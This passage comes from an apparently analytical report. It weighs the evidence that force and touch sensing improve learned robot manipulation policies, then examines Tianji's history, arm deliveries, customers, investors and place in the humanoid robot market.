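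The big differences came with unfamiliar objects, whose colours and shapes can mislead a policy that learned mainly from images. Liu and colleagues also knocked a box out of the robot's arms after a successful lift. With the camera-only policy, the robot lifted an unfamiliar box again in 4 of 30 attempts and often stayed still. With the best force policy, it succeeded in 27 of 30. When the arms lose the box, the joint torques return to their earlier values, which gives the policy a clear cue to start again.

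### Inserting plugs

Force data made the greatest difference with plugs. Zhang and colleagues gave torque readings to π0, the predecessor of π0.5, on a low-cost two-armed robot. The robot plugged in a charger in 17 of 20 attempts and a USB plug in 17 of 20, compared with none of 20 for either without the readings. After a misaligned attempt, it could use the change in torque to try again.

Zhang and colleagues achieved these gains without torque sensors by estimating torque from motor current. They note that poor calibration, noise and heat can spoil the estimate. Their camera-only policy's score of zero suggests that it was weak, which would exaggerate the benefit of torque data.

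The experiment by Xing and colleagues is a cleaner test of GENTO's second claim because all their policies used the same controller, stiff sideways and soft along the direction of insertion. Soft control therefore can't explain the differences between the policies. The connectors had clearances of tens of micrometres, and the policies learned from 100 demonstrations for each connector.

| Connector | Camera only | Plus wrist force | Plus fingertip touch |
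|---|---|---|---|
| 15 positions | 70% | 93% | 100% |
| 6 positions | 66% | 87% | 98% |
| 4 positions | 40% | 89% | 96% |

Adding wrist force data raised success rates by 22 to 49 percentage points, and adding fingertip touch data raised them by another 7 to 10. With the 4-position connector, the average peak force fell from 13.6 newtons to 6.3 with wrist force data and 5.3 with both. The paper reports 50 attempts per test, but several of the percentages aren't possible with 50 attempts, so some tests must have had a different number.

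The advantage carried over only partly to connectors not in the training data. The full system inserted a USB plug in 67% of attempts, compared with 48% for the camera-only policy. On two other connectors, its success rates were 29% and 36%, compared with 3% and zero. Ten demonstrations with the second of these raised the system's success rate on it from 36% to 90%.

Force feedback can also improve the demonstrations robots learn from. In *PACE* (2026), people guided a robot as it inserted a two-pin plug, and for some demonstrations, motors in the controls let them feel the contact. A policy trained on the demonstrations with feedback succeeded in 17 of 30 attempts, compared with 7 of 30 for a policy trained on those without it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large in about one experiment in 60. For keys, three-pin plugs, USB and Ethernet, people without feedback succeeded less than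 30% of the time, too rarely to collect enough demonstrations for a comparison.

Liu and colleagues found a similar benefit when they used the arm's joint torques to drive motors in the operator's controls. Operators completed 65% more tasks and took 37% less time. The new controls also supported their own weight, so the torque feedback may not explain all of the improvement. Even so, this use of torque sensors supports GENTO's second claim for a reason its article doesn't mention. Better demonstrations could help even a policy that never receives force readings.

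### Why extra readings can do harm

Giving a policy force readings doesn't necessarily improve it. Yu and colleagues tried the simplest method, appending six force and torque values to the robot's other readings. This raised π0's average success rate only from 37.3% to 40.2%, and it cut the rate for a faster version of the model from 31.0% to 14.2%.

Liu and colleagues suggest that policies learn to give force readings little weight because the readings are close to zero until the robot touches something, while the images change all the time. During training, a policy can therefore reproduce most of the demonstrations from the images alone. To counter this, the team blurred the images at the start of training and gradually sharpened them. On the pivoting task, this produced 17 to 21 successes in 25 attempts, depending on the method, compared with 15 to 17 when the blur stayed constant.

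The format of the readings also matters. Zhang and colleagues fed recent joint torque readings to the part of the model that generates movements. The robot plugged in the charger in 16 of 20 attempts when they compressed these readings into one token (a single unit of input), but in 7 when each moment had its own token. The extra tokens probably disrupted patterns the model had already learned.

Yu and colleagues addressed this by adding force data only after the model had processed the images and words. A small network then sends each piece of input to one of four specialized subnetworks. When the researchers partly hid the plug and socket from the cameras, this version succeeded in 90% of attempts, compared with 60% for the camera-only π0 and 30% for π0 with raw force readings. Across all five tests with changed conditions, however, the force model averaged 64% and the best camera-only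 model 53%, a much smaller gap than in the main experiment.

Recording force therefore makes a company's training data more useful only if its training method uses the readings.

### Robbyant's LingBot-Touch

The largest of these studies comes from Robbyant, the robotics unit of Ant Group, which invested in Tianji in September. TechNode's *Ant Group’s Robbyant open-sources tactile AI model for robot hands* (2026) reported the release of Robbyant's model, LingBot-Touch, on 10 November, the week of CoRL.

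LingBot-Touch turns readings from different touch sensors into a common form that a policy can use. Han and colleagues trained it on almost 5,000 hours of recordings. Two-thirds came from people wearing gloves with touch sensors and the rest from teleoperated robot hands. They first mapped every sensing point to its position on a standard fingertip to make readings from different hands comparable. Then they hid most of the points and trained the model to predict an internal summary of the hidden contact from the visible points. Predicting the raw readings worked less well because most of them are zero.

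Hiding too many points at the start made the training unstable. If an object touches k points and the program hides 80% of all points at random, the chance that it hides the whole contact is about

0.8ᵏ

If a contact registers at three points, hiding 80% of all points gives a 51% chance of hiding all three, so about half of such examples would show no trace of the contact. Han and colleagues therefore began by hiding 40%, which reduces the chance to 6%, and raised the share to 80% over the first 300 training steps.

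They tested the finished model with four policies on 26 tasks, with 20 attempts per task. Raw touch readings raised the average score by 7 to 11 points, depending on the policy, and LingBot-Touch raised it by 14 to 25. Raw readings lowered the score in 22 of the 104 combinations of task and policy. When moving an egg replica between holders, for example, Robbyant's own policy scored 65% without touch data, 29% with raw readings and 66% with LingBot-Touch.

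Six of the tasks used ROBOTERA's XHand1, a hand whose type of sensor was not in the training data. LingBot-Touch still added 14 to 25 points on this hand, while raw readings changed the averages by between −2 and +5. A hand maker could therefore benefit from touch data recorded on other companies' sensors. *Heterogeneous Tactile Transformer*, accepted for CoRL 2026, describes another attempt to pool data from different touch sensors.

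The paper reports its scores as success rates, but most tasks award points for each stage. When sorting mahjong tiles by touch, a robot earns one point for grasping the tile, then three more for placing it in the correct tray or one more for placing it in a wrong tray. A robot that put every tile in the wrong tray would score 50%. Robbyant also chose tasks in which touch matters, so the gains would probably be smaller in ordinary housework.

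### Learning without force

The best evidence against GENTO's second claim comes from NVIDIA. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people, with no force readings. Software estimated wrist and finger positions in each frame, and the model learned to predict how they would move. The model then learned five tasks from robot demonstrations, 100 for most tasks and 20 for the simplest.

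All five tasks involve contact: rolling up a shirt, separating one card from a deck, picking up fruit with tongs, unscrewing a bottle cap and moving liquid with a syringe. The robot completed an average of 30% of the steps with 1,000 hours of human video and 71% with 20,000 hours. NVIDIA (2026) used this research for GR00T N1.7, released in April. The model's inputs are images, an instruction and the robot's positions and speeds.

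Going from 1,000 to 20,000 hours means doubling the data about 4.3 times, so each doubling added roughly

(71 − 30) ÷ 4.3 ≈ 9.5 percentage points

At that rate, three more doublings would bring the score to almost 100%, so the curve has to flatten. The "scaling law" that NVIDIA advertises fits the model's error in predicting human movements almost perfectly, but there are only a few data points for the robot's score. Pei adds that the result may depend on the robot having a humanlike hand with 22 degrees of freedom.

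*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) reports the same trend from a second group. The experiment kept the robot data fixed and increased the human video in four steps, from none to 7,831 hours. Success on four real tasks rose at every step. Useful data can therefore come from a robot without force sensing or from a person with a camera and no robot.

Results from cheap position-controlled arms also count against the need for force sensing. Liu and colleagues note that low-cost systems in which a robot arm copies the joint positions of a second, hand-guided arm have become popular for collecting demonstrations. Most of these systems give the operator no force feedback, yet laboratories have used them to train policies for fine manipulation.

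Cameras also show some contact indirectly, such as when a sponge flattens, a card bends, or a plug stops moving while the hand continues. Joint positions can help too. When a soft arm presses on something, its hand stops noticeably short of its target, and a policy that receives both the target and the actual position can learn what the gap means. Friction in the joints blurs this signal, and the gap is much harder to measure on a stiff arm.

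### What cameras miss

Human video can't teach a model to notice a contact the camera doesn't show. *PACE* describes a three-pin plug whose pins disappear from view during final alignment. With a clearance of 0.1 mm, a small sideways force appears before the plug jams, while the camera image hardly changes.

Han and colleagues found the largest gains at moments that are hard to judge by camera, such as when a zipper's slider engages. LingBot-Touch raised the score of Robbyant's policy on the zipper task from 11% to 55%, and its score for pulling a spray bottle's trigger far enough from 42.5% to 87.5%. Another policy, T-Rex, improved from 32% to 92% at releasing a memory card from its slot, and reached 84% with raw touch alone.

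Two of the policies in the test, π0.5 and Robbyant's own, had already been trained on large datasets, and LingBot-Touch still added 22 and 25 points. But neither is GR00T N1.7 or GR00T 2, and more human video might have narrowed the gap. Zheng and colleagues used Sharpa Wave hands, as Han and colleagues did for 20 of their tasks. The hand has touch sensors in its fingertips, so NVIDIA could repeat its scaling experiment on the same hand with and without touch.

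Human recordings can also include force. Sarusi's glove records fingertip force in newtons while a head camera films the task, with no robot present. The robot hand that later performs the task has no touch sensors and estimates force from its motor currents. This is promising for the use of force data but not necessarily for GENTO, because people wearing gloves can collect the data without Tianji's arms.

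### Which tasks benefit, and by how much

The evidence that force readings help is strongest for inserting plugs and connectors. Xing and colleagues measured a gain of 22 to 49 percentage points, which is the best estimate because their camera-only policy had the same soft controller and was reasonably good. Zhang and colleagues found a gain of 85 points with chargers and USB plugs, which is probably near the upper end of what to expect.

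For wiping and similar work, the benefit is smaller or less certain. When Han and colleagues' robots wiped a stain from a plate, LingBot-Touch added 8 or 9 points to the two policies that already did well and 23 to 25 to the other two. Yu and colleagues' robot peeled 14.1 cm of cucumber per stroke with force data and 10.3 cm without it, and needed 7 strokes instead of 14 to clean the cucumber.

There is less evidence about assembly beyond connectors. *FAVLA* (2026) tests a model that updates its movements more often when it predicts a change in force. The paper reports 88.8% success on five precise, contact-heavy tasks, 19 points above the best rival. *TouchWorld* (2026) reports 65.0% success on six long tasks that need dexterous hands, 16 points above its best rival. The lead grew to 18.5 points when people disturbed the robot. Both papers compare a new system with older ones, so some of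 the advantage may not come from force or touch.

Force data makes little difference to whether a robot can do ordinary tasks. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, π0 succeeded in 68 of 80 attempts without torque data and 70 of 80 with it when pouring liquid, stacking cubes, pushing an object into position or opening a drawer.

Force data can still change how gently a robot works. Sarusi trained two policies to pick up a plastic cup, one with force readings and one without. Each succeeded in all 25 attempts, but the typical grip force was 1.2 newtons with force readings and 2.55 newtons without. The test covered one kind of cup in one position, and the operator who judged the results knew which policy was running.

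None of the five main studies made the most important comparison for Tianji, between joint torque sensors and motor current on the same arm. Liu and colleagues found that torque readings from Franka's Panda arm could be too noisy for subtle force adjustments, yet Franka lists roughly the same torque resolution for the Panda as GENTO does for Tianji. For a laboratory that wants a policy to insert plugs, the evidence is better for buying a wrist sensor, and perhaps touch-sensitive fingertips, than for paying extra for a torque sensor in every joint.

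## Tianji's history, production and customers

Tianji has sold thousands of robot arms with joint torque sensors. Ten years ago, its business was automating factories that made phone parts. It now supplies arms to humanoid makers and, through GENTO, competes with some of them.

### From phone parts to robot arms

Tianji's original owner, Everwin Precision, makes phone and laptop casings, connectors and battery parts. In April 2017 it announced a joint venture with Yaskawa, a Japanese company that was one of the world's four big robot makers. The partners planned to invest RMB 100 million, with Everwin holding 65%, according to a stockbroker's note, *长盈精密：员工持股彰显信心，与安川合作深度布局 3C 自动化* (丁 and 王, 2017). Yaskawa would provide technology, patents and manufacturing processes. In return, Everwin would favour robots from Yaskawa and the joint venture when equipping its factories.

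The joint venture, Guangdong Tianji Robot, began in July 2017, according to EtherCAT Technology Group's *Guangdong Tianji Robot*. That is probably why *Chinese Robotics Startup Tianji Bags USD147.4 Million From GL Ventures, Meituan* (Dou, 2026) gives 2017 as Tianji's founding date. But Tianji Robot is a subsidiary of Tianji Intelligence, which makes the Marvin arms. Everwin set up Tianji Intelligence itself, according to its annual report, *2024 年年度报告* (2025), published under its Chinese name, 长盈精密.

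The sensor work that GENTO dates to 2015 would have begun inside Everwin, two years before the Yaskawa venture. None of these sources names the engineers or describes an early sensor. A short company profile from EtherCAT Technology Group, which promotes a network standard for industrial machines, mentions a cloud platform that tracks each robot's components but no torque sensors, though a profile that short could easily omit them.

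GENTO also says Tianji has delivered more than 30,000 industrial robots. Many of them probably went to Everwin's own factories. In 2023, the last full year in which Everwin controlled Tianji, the whole Everwin group sold RMB 50.3 million of robots and smart equipment to outside customers. At an illustrative price of RMB 30,000 for a small factory robot, that would be fewer than 1,700 robots. The figure excludes sales to Everwin's own factories because group accounts leave out sales between the group's companies. Tianji would have learned a lot about mass production from supplying its parent, but those sales are weak evidence of demand from other companies.

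### How Everwin gave up control

Everwin owned 78% of Tianji until March 2024, when it sold 30% to an investment firm, Hidden Hill Investment 117, for $12.7 million (about RMB 90 million). Tianji also raised its registered capital from RMB 100 million to 120 million, and Everwin chose not to contribute. Its stake therefore fell to

(78% − 30%) × 100 ÷ 120 = 40%

Everwin valued its remaining 40% at RMB 164.9 million, which implies a value of about RMB 412 million for the whole company. Tianji was losing money at the time, with a loss of RMB 7.9 million in the first quarter of 2024. Everwin recorded a gain of RMB 180 million on the deal, more than a fifth of its net profit for the year, mostly from revaluing the shares it kept.

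From April 2024, Everwin no longer included Tianji's sales and costs in its group accounts, which had been the best public record of Tianji's finances. The figures for Tianji's later growth come from the company itself, mostly through funding announcements and GENTO's publicity.

Everwin stayed in robotics independently of Tianji, setting up another subsidiary, Everwin Robotics, in June 2024. 长盈精密 reports that several humanoid makers in China and abroad chose the group as a supplier that year. One of the group's development projects was a cover for robot fingers. Everwin, Tianji's former parent, may therefore supply parts to Tianji's competitors.

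### Orders, capacity and deliveries

Tianji's publicity uses several large numbers that are easy to confuse, especially because "more than 10,000" appears three times with different meanings.

| Figure | What it measures | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 | Deliveries of humanoid "arms" or "dual arms" | Four months of 2025 | GENTO ("arms"); Gasgoo ("dual arms") |
| Over 10,000 | Orders for Marvin arms | First quarter of 2026 | Dou; Gasgoo |
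| Over 10,000 | Delivery capacity, with no period given | May 2026 | Dou |
| Over 10,000 | Total deliveries of the M6 | November 2026 | GENTO |

Dou writes that Tianji secured orders for more than 10,000 units in the first quarter, while Gasgoo says Tianji's order backlog passed 10,000 in that quarter, which can include orders from earlier months. Neither specifies how many orders were binding or when customers wanted delivery. The capacity figure is presumably annual, which would be about 830 units a month.

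It is also unclear whether a unit is one arm or two. If the 2,000 units in 2025 were pairs, Tianji delivered 4,000 arms. Dou calls Marvin a "dual-arm" series, so the May figures could well count pairs. The M6 figure more likely counts single arms, because GENTO describes the M6 as an arm and gives payloads per arm.

The delivery rates offer a rough check on whether the two delivery figures use the same unit, assuming that the four months were the last four of 2025, all 2,000 units were M6s, and Tianji had delivered none before. If the unit is the same, the rate rose from 500 units a month in 2025 to about 780 a month in 2026, which fits both the stated capacity and 智东西's report that deliveries grew quickly in 2026. If the 2025 figure counts pairs and the M6 figure counts single arms, the rate fell from 1,000 arms a month to about 580. Newer models such as the M6S Lite could have made up the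 difference, but it is simpler to conclude that both figures use the same unit.

On the safest reading, Tianji had delivered at least 10,000 single M6 arms by November, enough for 5,000 two-armed robots. If the company was counting pairs, it had delivered enough for 10,000 robots.

### Comparing Tianji with the humanoid market

The market research firm Counterpoint estimates that companies installed about 16,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, according to Robotics & Automation News (2026). Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026. 东方财富网's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026), which relays Counterpoint's later figures, reports more than 16,000 shipped in the third quarter. That is about as many as companies installed in all of 2025, and it brings shipments for the first three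 quarters of 2026 above 38,000.

At the third quarter's pace, the year would end at about 54,000. In August, Counterpoint Research forecast more than 50,000.

These totals are uncertain. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. Smart Analytics Global found 19,100 shipments worldwide, while a Chinese industry alliance claimed over 30,000, or 57% more, for Chinese makers alone. The three organizations may define a humanoid differently. For example, some may include robots on wheels or a fixed base while others exclude them.

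By Counterpoint's figures, the makers shipped roughly 54,000 humanoids between January 2025 and September 2026. Arms for 5,000 robots would equip 9% of them, and arms for 10,000 would equip 19%. These percentages are upper limits for Tianji's share because the M6 count runs about six weeks longer than Counterpoint's, and many M6 arms probably went onto laboratory benches or fixed bases, which Counterpoint doesn't count.

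The market open to an independent arm supplier is also much smaller than the total. AgiBot shipped about 9,700 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and Unitree more than 7,000, according to *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). That leaves about 5,300 for all other makers. If the two leaders make their own arms, the others needed about 10,600 arms in those six months. An order book of 10,000 single arms would nearly equal that demand. An order book of 10,000 pairs would be almost twice as large as that demand, so it would have to cover a longer period or include many buyers outside the humanoid industry.

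The third quarter looks better for a supplier like Tianji. AgiBot's share fell from 43% in the first half of the year to 28.8%, according to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. The lower share is about 4,600 robots, slightly below its quarterly average in the first half. The other makers' combined total rose from an average of about 6,200 a quarter to 11,400. Some of the growth may be Unitree's, but UBTECH also rose to third place.

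### Who buys the arms

Many of the robots in these totals don't need an arm like Tianji's. A robot that dances on stage, for example, has little need to measure the torque in its elbows. Entertainment, research, education and data collection accounted for more than 60% of shipments in the first half of 2026. 杨 reports that small humanoids, mainly AgiBot's Lingxi X2 and Unitree's G1, dominate these uses. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places, where some robots only greet people and others hand them things.

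Industrial work suits force control better but accounts for fewer robots. Manufacturing made up 13% of first-half shipments and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Robots used as shop assistants and guides made up another 19%. Some of these work in unstaffed pharmacies, where they have to pick up medicine boxes of many shapes.

Data-collection centres can buy many arms at once, because their output depends on how many robots they run. Leju, another Chinese humanoid maker, has placed its Kuafu robots in several of these centres. Tianji can sell to these centres by supplying arms to a company like Leju or by selling complete robots such as Skye.

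Tianji appears to have many small buyers. Gasgoo reports that the 2,000 units in 2025 went to more than 100 clients, an average of fewer than 20 each. That is enough for a research group or a pilot project but not for a production line. A few clients may have bought many more, and the orders in early 2026 may have been much bigger.

GENTO names four American universities among more than 400 customers, but does not list the 45 or so humanoid makers and AI companies. Outside laboratories have published experiments using Marvin arms. GENTO also mentions joint demonstrations of piano playing, milkshake mixing and liquid handling, without naming the partners. These demonstrations don't show that the arms can work a factory shift, and none of the published figures separates arms in daily commercial use from arms in laboratories.

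### Supplying rivals

Tianji now sells humanoids as well as supplying Marvin arms to companies that build their own. It told investors in May that it would expand into complete robots. By September, 智东西 was reporting that GENTO had a large batch of orders from China and abroad and had begun deliveries at scale, though the article gives no numbers.

The most immediate source of conflict is the supply of arms. If Tianji has orders for 10,000 units and can make about 10,000 a year, a customer who orders today may have to wait. Each Luna uses two arms that could have gone to that customer. A robot maker that misses its own delivery date because it lacks arms will want to know whether GENTO's robots also had to wait.

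Tianji also learns from its customers' orders how many robots they plan to build and when, and from their support requests which tasks strain the arms and which designs cause trouble. An engineer who helps a customer tune an arm for a new robot would find this information useful in designing the next Luna.

GENTO could also undercut Tianji's customers on price, though its advantage depends on how busy the factory is. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an arm costs Tianji RMB 30,000 to make and sells for RMB 50,000. A customer pays RMB 100,000 for a pair, while a pair for GENTO costs the company only RMB 60,000, so GENTO could sell the same robot for RMB 40,000 less. But if the factory is full, each pair used in a Luna replaces a sale that would have earned Tianji RMB 40,000 in profit, which cancels the advantage. GENTO therefore has the most room to undercut customers when orders for arms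 are weak, which is also when Tianji most needs those customers.

Customers can protect themselves by designing their robots to accept a second supplier's arm. Realman, Huayan Robotics, Flexiv and JAKA all make seven-jointed arms that could compete for such orders. However, a different arm needs new control software and may make old training data less useful. Methods that transfer skills between robots, such as NVIDIA's X-Adapt, could make switching easier and customers less dependent on Tianji.

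Customers also have reasons to accept the arrangement. By running its own humanoids, Tianji can find faults in the arms before its customers do. Research laboratories don't compete with Luna, and an AI company that mainly sells software may welcome another robot to run it on. Unitree sells both arms and complete humanoids, so the combination isn't unusual.

Tianji may be using the separate brand to reassure the humanoid makers. Calling GENTO "independent" lets Tianji present its arm business as a neutral supplier. Real separation would also require safeguards, such as rules on who sees customers' information and how the company allocates arms during a shortage. GENTO's article mentions no such rules.

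### The investors

Tianji raised money twice in 2026. On 25 May it announced RMB 1 billion ($147.4 million) from a combined Series B and B+ round, at a valuation of nearly RMB 10 billion. GL Ventures, the venture capital arm of the investment firm Hillhouse, led the round with Meituan, a Chinese delivery and local services company. Tencent, Gaorong Ventures and others also took part.

The valuation was about 24 times the one implied by Everwin's accounts in March 2024. Some of the increase is the newly invested money, but most reflects investors' expectations for humanoids. Kinova charges $45,000, or about RMB 305,000, for its torque-sensing arm. At that price, 10,000 single arms would bring in only about RMB 3 billion. At an illustrative RMB 50,000 each, they would bring in RMB 500 million, a twentieth of the valuation. Investors must therefore expect Tianji to sell far more arms than it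 had on order, or to earn much more per robot by selling complete robots.

In September, Ant Group and the Belgian investment company Sofina led a Series B++ round, in which Gaorong and Tencent invested again. 智东西 reports neither the amount nor a new valuation. The money is for research, mass production and expansion abroad.

Tianji's investors Ant and Meituan could also bring it orders. Ant owns Robbyant, which developed the LingBot-Touch model and needs robots to train and test its software on. Meituan already works with the humanoid maker Galbot on automated pharmacies. But these links could worry Tianji's other customers. An AI company that competes with Robbyant might hesitate to discuss its plans with a supplier partly owned by Ant. The seriousness of this problem depends on what information Ant is entitled to as a shareholder, which 智东西 doesn't report.

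### Prices and the American market

Neither GENTO's article nor the reports on Tianji's funding give a price for a Marvin arm, Marvin Pro or Luna. A laboratory choosing between a Marvin and a cheaper arm with a wrist sensor needs the price of the whole system, including the controller, software support and repairs.

Tianji plans to set up sales and technical support teams in North America. According to Dou, it wants to become a core supplier to leading AI robotics companies outside China, and the stand in Austin fits that plan. Local support would also help universities, because sending an arm with a failed joint back to Dongguan could stop an experiment for weeks, while a local technician with spare joint modules might repair it in a day.

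Neither Dou nor GENTO discusses tariffs or American restrictions on Chinese robots. Tariffs would raise the price for every American buyer. Purchasing rules could matter more to universities, which often buy equipment with federal grants that may restrict where it comes from.
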